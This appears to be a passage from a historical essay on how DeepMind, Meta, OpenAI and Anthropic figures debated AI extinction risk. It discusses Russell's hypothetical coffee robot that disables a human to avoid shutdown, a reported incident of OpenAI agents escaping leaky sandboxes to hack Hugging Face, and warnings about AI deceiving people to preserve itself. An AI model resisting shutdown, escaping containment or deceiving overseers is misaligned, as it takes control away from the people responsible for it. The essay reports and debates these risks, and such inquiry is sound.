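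The most detailed version of the plan is in 新智元, which compiled other people's reporting, so the figures deserve some caution. DeepMind would have left with $5 billion in backing, including $1 billion promised by Hoffman. Its board would have had nine seats, three each for DeepMind, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and independent members. A decision would presumably have needed five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have outvoted the other without the support of at least two independent members.

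Hassabis and his colleagues took the idea to Page and later to his successor, Sundar Pichai. Google answered that AI mattered too much to its search and cloud businesses. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May, and Slashdot excerpted its report in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Earlier in May, Google had announced that it would double the size of its own AI ethics team.

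DeepMind got a review by Google's Advanced Technology Review Council instead of independence. Most of the council's members were Google executives. Suleyman, who had by then moved from DeepMind to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, also had seats. DeepMind told the Journal that it had explored various structures with Alphabet over the years and was happy with the partnership.

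It is hard to see how the founders could have won. They had bargaining power before the sale and used it to get a promise. Afterwards Google owned the shares and covered DeepMind's large losses. The founders could only threaten to quit, which would have left the technology with Google and removed the people most worried about it. Even $5 billion might not have sustained an independent DeepMind for long. In 2018 Musk told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars every year, and DeepMind would probably have had to find another rich partner, as OpenAI did with Microsoft.

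The talks are good evidence that the founders' concern was sincere, because a company that talks about doom for publicity doesn't spend years on it in closed meetings with its owner. A sceptic could fairly say that executives always want more autonomy, and that the plan would have given DeepMind's leaders three seats in charge of what they thought would be the most important technology in history. OpenAI's founders would have agreed. But people who only wanted power would have had little reason to give three seats to independent members who could outvote them.

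What the founders were willing to give up is less clear. Hassabis and Legg stayed after Google refused. They may have reasoned, as in the race argument, that a worried person does more good inside Google than outside it. Much of the inside story also comes from Mallaby, who talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so it probably presents Hassabis's motives favorably.

### Hinton's departure in 2023

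OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's leaders panicked. On 20 April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis took charge of the combined unit. He was now hurrying because of OpenAI, whose founders had rushed in 2015 because they feared him. Around the time of the merger he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

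Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public eleven days after the merger. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, had worked there part-time for about a decade, at Brain rather than DeepMind. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work.

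The newspaper's story gave some readers the impression that Hinton had left to criticise Google. He corrected this the same day, writing that he had wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach while innovating boldly.

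Hinton was 75 and had also said he was getting too old for technical work, so he gave up less by resigning than a 30-year-old researcher would have. But his warnings are hard to explain as strategy, because he had no product to advertise and he praised the employer he was leaving. It is even harder to call him naive about the technology, though many people who know it just as well think he is wrong about where it leads.

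### Safety plans and the case for slowing down

Google DeepMind has since put its safety plans in writing. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, describes levels of dangerous capability at which the company would add security or restrict a model's release. In April 2025 it published a 145-page paper on AGI safety, which Fortune covered under a headline about AGI by 2030 and threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported that Google had published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

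These documents are far more specific about the danger than anything the founders got in 2014, but they bind Google much less, because Google wrote them, applies them to itself and can revise them. In February 2025, for example, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Hassabis seems to have concluded that someone other than Google would have to bind the company. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In his July essay he wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away", and that people could handle the technical risks only with time and space that they weren't giving themselves. He asked the US government to set up a standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American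 stockbrokers. Companies would hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

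As with the nine-seat board, Hassabis again wanted to include independent experts, and he told Axios that they should hold a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But a rule that applies to every laboratory puts Google at much less of a disadvantage than one that applies only to DeepMind. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised the plan.

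The industry would pay for the body and help write its first tests, which gives some grounds to suspect regulatory capture. But Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which spares most start-ups, and he wants the body to develop its own secret tests. The part about slowing down would also hurt the incumbents most.

Three weeks later Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, writing to staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". In the memos collected in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind day to day and reports to Pichai, promised "absolute intention and velocity". DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff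 burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers there said it was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a small step in a gradual trend. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By then, Hassabis no longer set Gemini's schedule.

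### Did DeepMind's staff fight over extinction?

DeepMind's employees have argued with Google in public, but mostly about weapons. In 2024 a group of them signed a letter asking Google to end military access to DeepMind's technology, and three months later they had received no real answer. In April 2026 Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a protest letter, and Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May a group in London began trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

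The departure closest to a resignation over existential risk was that of Alex Turner, who left in June 2026 after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes sending Hassabis a proposal to restrict military use. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who did not act on it before Google signed a deal that senior managers had told Turner it wouldn't sign. Turner also pointed out that Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and later co-wrote the post that dropped Google's own ban. Turner wrote that this contradicts Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles".

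Some readers connected this to the conditions of the 2014 sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls the episode "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on terms that were supposed to prevent it.

In September, after a researcher leaving Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, Turner said he had left over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*. In his essay, however, Turner gave the Pentagon deal as his reason for leaving. He may well have had both reasons, but the essay deserves more weight because he wrote it about the decision itself, while he made the remark for a news story about someone else.

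DeepMind has had no public fight over extinction comparable to OpenAI's. One explanation is that its leaders readily say AI could be catastrophic, which leaves safety researchers less to fight about. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and so did Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, who told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction were "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about them. Google employees also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow AI down, without any visible quarrel with their managers.

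The other explanation is that the fights happened and outsiders didn't hear about them. The autonomy talks support this, because DeepMind's leaders spent years in a serious dispute with Google over who should control AGI, and the public learned how it ended only from a leak. Hinton's explanation for resigning also suggests that people who stay at Google watch what they say. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early arguments comes from Musk's lawsuit, but no comparable case has made Hassabis's correspondence with Page and Pichai public.

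## Baidu and Facebook researchers who called the fear premature

Some developers outside OpenAI and DeepMind thought the subject was a waste of time. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview from the same month as Altman's blog post on superhuman AI, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" from his and his colleagues' work to killer robots.

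Ng soon began comparing worries about evil AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, and he repeated the comparison for years. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") contains a longer version. In it, Ng said that people may one day have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and somebody might ask how anyone could not care. "Well, it's just not productive to work on that right now," he said. He guessed that evil AI was hundreds or maybe thousands of years away.

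Ng argued that safety work wasn't yet useful, as well as that the danger was far off, and in 2015 it was fairly hard to say what an AI safety researcher should work on. But useful work didn't require a dangerous machine. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" later used a simple game-playing agent, which ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching, to show that training can instil the wrong goal.

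Ng's dates were less well supported. In an interview reposted by Ciencia en Canoa (2015), he said the future was so uncertain that he didn't know what would happen in five years. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any forecast about AI, including one that puts the danger centuries away.

Ng told a conference that he had nothing against committees on existential risk but wouldn't want to sit on one, according to Fortune (2016). He was more worried about jobs, and complained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI whitewashed job displacement. This was an early version of the argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction, which he and others pressed much harder in 2023.

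### Zuckerberg and Musk, 2017

In July 2017 a viewer of one of Mark Zuckerberg's live broadcasts mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear. Zuckerberg replied that he was "really optimistic" and didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" (World Economic Forum, 2017). He called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

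Zuckerberg then mentioned that a Facebook paper had won a prize at a computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as a hint that he understood the subject well enough. Neither man gave the other an argument, since Musk didn't explain what Zuckerberg had failed to understand, and a prize for image recognition has little bearing on what a superintelligent system would do.

Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, joined by some Facebook researchers, tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. A company investing heavily in AI has an obvious reason to sound reassuring, though critics usually attribute strategic motives to the people who raise the alarm.

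### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who made the arguments that Zuckerberg hadn't, was one of the researchers at that meeting. He ran Facebook's AI research and later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct, and AI systems never went through natural selection. Orangutans are very clever, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. On this view, people link intelligence with power because they descend from primates who used intelligence to gain power.

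People who fear AI can accept nearly all of this. It is close to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. They disagree with the researchers about what happens when a capable system pursues a harmless-looking goal and people are in the way.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

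Let *q* be the chance that the human switches the robot off. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *q* if it leaves the human alone and with certainty if it presses the button, so it presses whenever *q* is above zero.

Zador objected that real people fight back. If *r* is the chance that an attack gets the robot stopped, the robot should attack only when *r* is less than *q*. LeCun objected that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out a safeguard. If the designers add a penalty *k* for harming people, measured in cups of coffee, the robot attacks only when *q* − *r* is greater than *k*. Since *q* − *r* can't exceed one, a penalty of one cup is enough to protect the human.

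That is a good answer for this robot, but the penalty covers only the harms the designers thought of. Zador himself pointed out that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field round its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many such exceptions to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

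LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that its owners can change its objective when it misbehaves. If it still went wrong, he said, a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that these guard machines would have weapons and might be misaligned too.

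When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell took this to mean that the company had given a system with billions of users the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

Bengio, who was trying to mediate, thought such corrections get harder as systems become more powerful, because each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. If Bengio read them correctly, they disagreed more about acceptable risk than about machines.

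### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's second argument is that the systems everyone is frightened of can't become generally intelligent. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he gives three limits:

- A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because there are finitely many. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, so the method works badly on the physical world.
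- A pure LLM lacks a world model, meaning something that predicts how an action will change the state of the world. Without one, it can't plan properly in a situation it has never met.
- Companies cover the gaps by training on experts' answers, but there is no end to the questions people might ask, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a simple one.

His alternative learns an abstract summary of its input and makes predictions about that summary, ignoring details that nobody could predict. Similarly, physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

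LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said this would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a talk in which he thought it could take five to ten years, using designs other than LLMs. Hinton had already given up his own, much longer estimate by 2023.

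When Fridman asked about the dangers, LeCun brought up the complaint that "LLMs are not controllable" and agreed with it. His case for safety applies to a different kind of AI, which would choose each action by optimising an objective with built-in guardrails, such as obeying humans. His argument is much less reassuring if LLMs become dangerous before anyone builds that kind of AI.

### Will engineers make AI safe, as they did aircraft?

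The third argument is that AI can be made safe through gradual refinement. LeCun told Fridman that nobody discovered a general principle that makes turbojets safe. Engineers refined them over decades, and they became safer as they improved. He expects AI to develop in the same way, starting with machines about as smart as a cat, with engineers correcting the guardrails as they go. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone. He argued that if one system did go rogue, other people's well-behaved systems would police it.

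Aircraft engineers could learn from crashes because a crash left other engineers alive to investigate it. Bengio's objection that mistakes do more harm as systems gain power applies to this part of the analogy. An engine also can't deceive the engineers testing it, whereas Bengio has since warned about AI that deceives people to preserve itself (Goldman, 2026).

Some people who expect gradual progress are still worried. The safety researcher Paul Christiano long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

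### Far off, or harmless?

Ng and LeCun conflated the claim that dangerous AI is far off with the claim that very capable AI wouldn't be dangerous, though each needs its own evidence. Ng relied mostly on the first, since he accepted that some AI might eventually turn evil, while LeCun has defended both.

The first claim has held up badly. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, cited "frontier math breakthroughs" and faster scientific research. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and AI already does part of it. "Hundreds of years" now looks like a very poor guess. LeCun's "at least a decade" runs to 2034, so it could still be right.

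LeCun can partly defend his prediction about LLMs. At a press event in Seoul in October, he said that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He had told Manyika that these fields are exceptions because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can check its own work. He also says that models which search through many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". This may be fair as engineering, but it makes his prediction hard to test, because he can attribute LLMs' successes to a different kind of system.

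The exceptions also pose a problem for LeCun's argument, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. If he is right that human-level AI needs a new design, automated researchers might help find it.

None of this settles the second claim. A proof is evidence of how well a system reasons, and LeCun and Russell agree that reasoning ability doesn't fix a system's goals. A machine could prove every theorem in the textbooks without wanting to harm or control anyone. But the results do affect how much time there is to make AI safe. Turbojets took decades to make safe, and LeCun's method may not have that long if AI speeds up its own development.

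The behaviour of AI agents is better evidence on the second claim, though people interpret it differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

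LeCun may well be right about the cause. But in 2019 he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes, and by his own account a leading AI company later did something similar. The hack also fits Russell's description of a machine that causes harm by doing exactly what somebody asked. In LeCun's favour, the hack was not a catastrophe, and companies can learn from it to build better sandboxes, which is how he expects safety to improve.

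After he mediated, Bengio became one of the most alarmed people in the field, then told Goldman in January 2026 that new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". By November he was warning of danger in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These positions are compatible, since a problem can have a technical solution that companies are too rushed to find.

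### Meta changes course

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and LeCun stayed on as its chief AI scientist. He called existential fears "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He also defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. He told Fridman that the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems was a much bigger danger than anything else about AI. His support for open models follows from his view of the risk, and if he is wrong, the policy is hard to reverse because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

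Zuckerberg's position shifted more than LeCun's. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In April 2024 he said only that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to build the kind of AI people had feared. The lab relied on language models, which LeCun considered a dead end, and he left Meta at the end of that year.

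Not all of LeCun's successors at Meta share his calm. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. LeCun, meanwhile, told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks", as quoted in the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### What Ng and LeCun hold now

Ng has barely changed his mind. In 2023 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

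The Mars comparison isn't enough to support Ng's estimate. Even if he put the chance of dangerously capable AI this century at only 1%, the chance of such AI killing everyone would have to be one in 100,000 to reach his figure. By late 2026, a figure as low as 1% is hard to defend, so nearly all his confidence has to come from the claim that such AI would be very unlikely to kill everyone. He has argued for that claim much less than LeCun has.

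LeCun told Forlini that he doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He thinks the real damage comes from the warnings, which he told Axios were harming teenagers' mental health (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

The two men now explain the fear differently. Ng thinks the industry stokes it for publicity and to shape regulation. LeCun made a similar accusation in 2023, but he told Forlini that talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He blamed "paranoia" among effective altruists inside the companies and called Dario Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere.

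LeCun also has a commercial interest in this debate. His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*), and it benefits if customers believe that language models are a dead end. But he was making most of these arguments years before he had the company.

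## The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI planned for dangerous AI, which Ng and LeCun saw little reason to do. It published its plan as a Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left its board. In the Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

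In the Charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It wrote that it feared a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

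The promise addresses part of the problem with the race argument, since two careful labs would no longer push each other to cut corners at the end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and people who start a lab because they distrust the leader probably won't judge it generously. The promise also does nothing about competition before the final two years.

Another clause in the Charter says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. So the Charter committed the company both to leading the race and to dropping out of it under certain conditions. Dario Amodei, who became OpenAI's research director, helped to write it. According to a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished, he thought he had contributed more to it than Greg Brockman had, and was annoyed when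 Brockman discussed it on a podcast.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety concerns would make it publish less, and ten months later they did. On 14 February 2019 the lab announced GPT-2, a language model that Amodei's team had helped to build. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the lab had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could write coherent paragraphs and do some translation and summarising without specific training.

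OpenAI released a paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the full dataset, as the digital-rights group EFF noted at the time. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". This was a fairly modest concern about misuse, and OpenAI didn't say that GPT-2 could escape human control or kill anyone.

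Many researchers found OpenAI's decision not to publish the full GPT-2 model funny or irritating. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the lab to publish it, reproduced some of the jokes from Reddit and pointed out that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model and that several groups were already building larger and larger models. Others accused OpenAI of seeking hype. A former OpenAI intern discussed that charge in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but had been "pretty shocked" by the model's story about English-speaking unicorns. In late 2016, the former intern had searched the output of an earlier kind of model for a single plausible sentence.

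EFF made the better criticism that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Outsiders couldn't check whether the full model was dangerous, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Any company that withholds a model on safety grounds has this problem, which is one reason it is so hard to satisfy people who suspect the withholding is marketing.

OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers had to start considering misuse before releasing their work, and that fake media had never been so easy to make. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. According to OpenAI, the company Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model, and researchers in Seattle held back the large versions of GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2.

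The lab then released larger versions in stages. By August it had released one with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about half as many as the full version. Its six-month report, summarised in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. It also found no malicious use of the released versions and reported that five other groups had replicated the full version.

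In November 2019, about nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. The Verge (2019) reported that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its release schedule to give the developers of "future powerful models" a test case.

The result doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse. If GPT-2 was harmless, there would have been no misuse either way, and with five replicas in existence, OpenAI was no longer the only group that could have released such a model. The lab seems to have overestimated the danger of this model, which gives some support to the naive reading. The timing gives some support to the strategic reading, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a month after GPT-2 brought it a flurry of press coverage. But OpenAI eventually gave the model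 away. In 2020, it kept control of GPT-3 and chose which customers could use it, which was both safer and better for business.

### Why the careful researchers needed so much money

Amodei was partly responsible for OpenAI's need for investors. In a 26-page internal paper written in 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", he argued that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale, so a bigger model will be cleverer. His team later worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as it grows. If he was right, the lab with the most computing power would lead, and no charity could afford that much for long.

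OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn. The company later said the cap was meant to keep it from being tempted to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In May 2026, Altman told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise the money the work required, Axios reported. Amodei would have had little basis for disputing how much money was needed.

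Amodei disputed the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The fullest account is Kevin Roose's in The Atlantic (September 2026), based on interviews with more than 150 people. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn retold it in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Amodei wanted the contract to protect the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a safer project. The most likely way to keep that promise would be to let the safer project buy OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no power to block a sale. Altman told him Microsoft had refused. Amodei became convinced that Altman had conceded the point to close the deal, or had never raised it, and had then lied to him.

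If Amodei was right, OpenAI had weakened its most important safety promise about a year after making it. But Altman's report could also have been true, since a company investing $1 billion has good reason to refuse a clause that lets a rival take over its investment.

### Promises, plots and a plan to sell AGI

By then Amodei had distrusted OpenAI's leaders for some time. In the autumn of 2017, an ethics adviser he had hired gave a presentation on how the lab might coordinate AI companies and eventually governments. Brockman saw a way to raise money from the idea. According to the Journal, he proposed selling AGI to all the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. The Atlantic, citing five people, reported that Brockman and Sutskever planned an auction among governments, reasoning that states would eventually take AGI from private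 companies, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it.

Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting. In December 2017 he wrote to the other leaders that the plan would make an arms race worse, might lead to atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) describes the plan more loosely, in terms of access to future AGI. The two sides may be remembering different parts of the same conversation, which began with international coordination and moved on to fundraising. Amodei's email is good evidence that somebody had proposed something he understood as a sale,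 but not of how serious the proposal was. The episode is strange either way, because that same autumn Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk control for fear of an "AGI dictatorship".

After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever weren't in charge, and Altman promised him they wouldn't be. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the other two that they could fire him if he did the job badly.

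Amodei began keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. During GPT-3's private test he asked for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer one that Altman hadn't mentioned. In 2020 Altman met the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, and suggested giving him access to GPT-3. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, stopped West from getting it.

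The worst quarrel took place in a conference room in early 2020. According to the Journal, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an OpenAI manager, of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis shouted at him.

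Other quarrels had little to do with safety. Amodei wanted Brockman kept off the language-model project. He was angry that Brockman and Altman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When he asked for a promotion in 2019, Altman had to assure the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

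### How the seven left

In 2019 Amodei thought about moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on the scaling laws, suggested that they take the safety-minded people and start a company instead. By late 2020 there were seven founders, who had a private chat channel called "BATNA", a negotiating term short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. The Journal reports that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. The Atlantic reports that he wanted the safety team to have a veto over new products, and that he expected Altman to refuse. He may well have made all three demands, so whether the dispute looks like a power struggle or a matter of principle depends on which report one reads.

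Lawyers for both sides agreed that the departing researchers could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but not for a year after that, and could take some research documents. Both sides also signed a non-disparagement agreement, which normally forbids former employees to criticise the company but in this case also forbade the company to criticise them. The agreement may be one reason the detailed accounts appeared years later and rely so much on unnamed sources.

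In December, near the end of an all-staff video meeting, Amodei announced that he and six others were leaving to found a lab devoted to safety. Clark typed "I love you all" in the chat. OpenAI then removed the seven from the call, closed their accounts and locked their laptops. More people followed. According to the Journal, nearly a dozen left in all, besides the Amodeis.

### What the break was about

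Amodei told an interviewer that he left OpenAI because he had stopped believing in its leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 he was less willing to discuss his departure, and said that results in the market and in "the court of public opinion" would matter more than "any drama about why who left what", as quoted by Business Today (2026).

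The journalist Karen Hao gives the fear of catastrophe a larger role. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, she writes that Anthropic's founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Her account conflicts with Amodei's less than it seems to, because she also writes that Amodei saw Altman's secrecy about the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as behaviour that could endanger humanity. At a company that expects to build AGI, a manager who shades the truth might do so about whether the AGI is safe.

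That reasoning is fair, but it allows any workplace grievance to be treated as a concern about existential risk. A former colleague told The Atlantic that Amodei would announce that something was morally right, and that "because of safety" became a quick way to win arguments. Staff outside the safety group resented this. People at OpenAI still privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and keen to look virtuous, and the Journal concludes that "power and credit" were among the reasons for the split.

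Less of Altman's side is on record. He thought the Amodeis were turning colleagues against him, and when Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela Amodei of inventing bureaucracy to get her way, Altman called it "tough but fair". In his 2026 testimony, he defended the for-profit structure but not his conduct towards the people who left.

The trial produced one small piece of evidence in Amodei's favour. He helped give Joshua Achiam the golden jackass that The American Bazaar described, and so sided with caution well before he had a company to promote. Fortune (2025) notes that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had also raised doubts about Altman's leadership by 2023, and neither had left with Amodei's group. The distrust was therefore probably sincere, though some people at OpenAI probably also disliked each other intensely.

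The founders gave up senior jobs at the leading lab for a company that at first had no computers and no settled name. Amodei's founding plan described a lab of about 50 people. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, which made each founder's stake worth more than $20 billion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Like OpenAI's early staff, the founders could not have counted on such wealth when they made their choice.

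### Anthropic's founding theory

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling useful products. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

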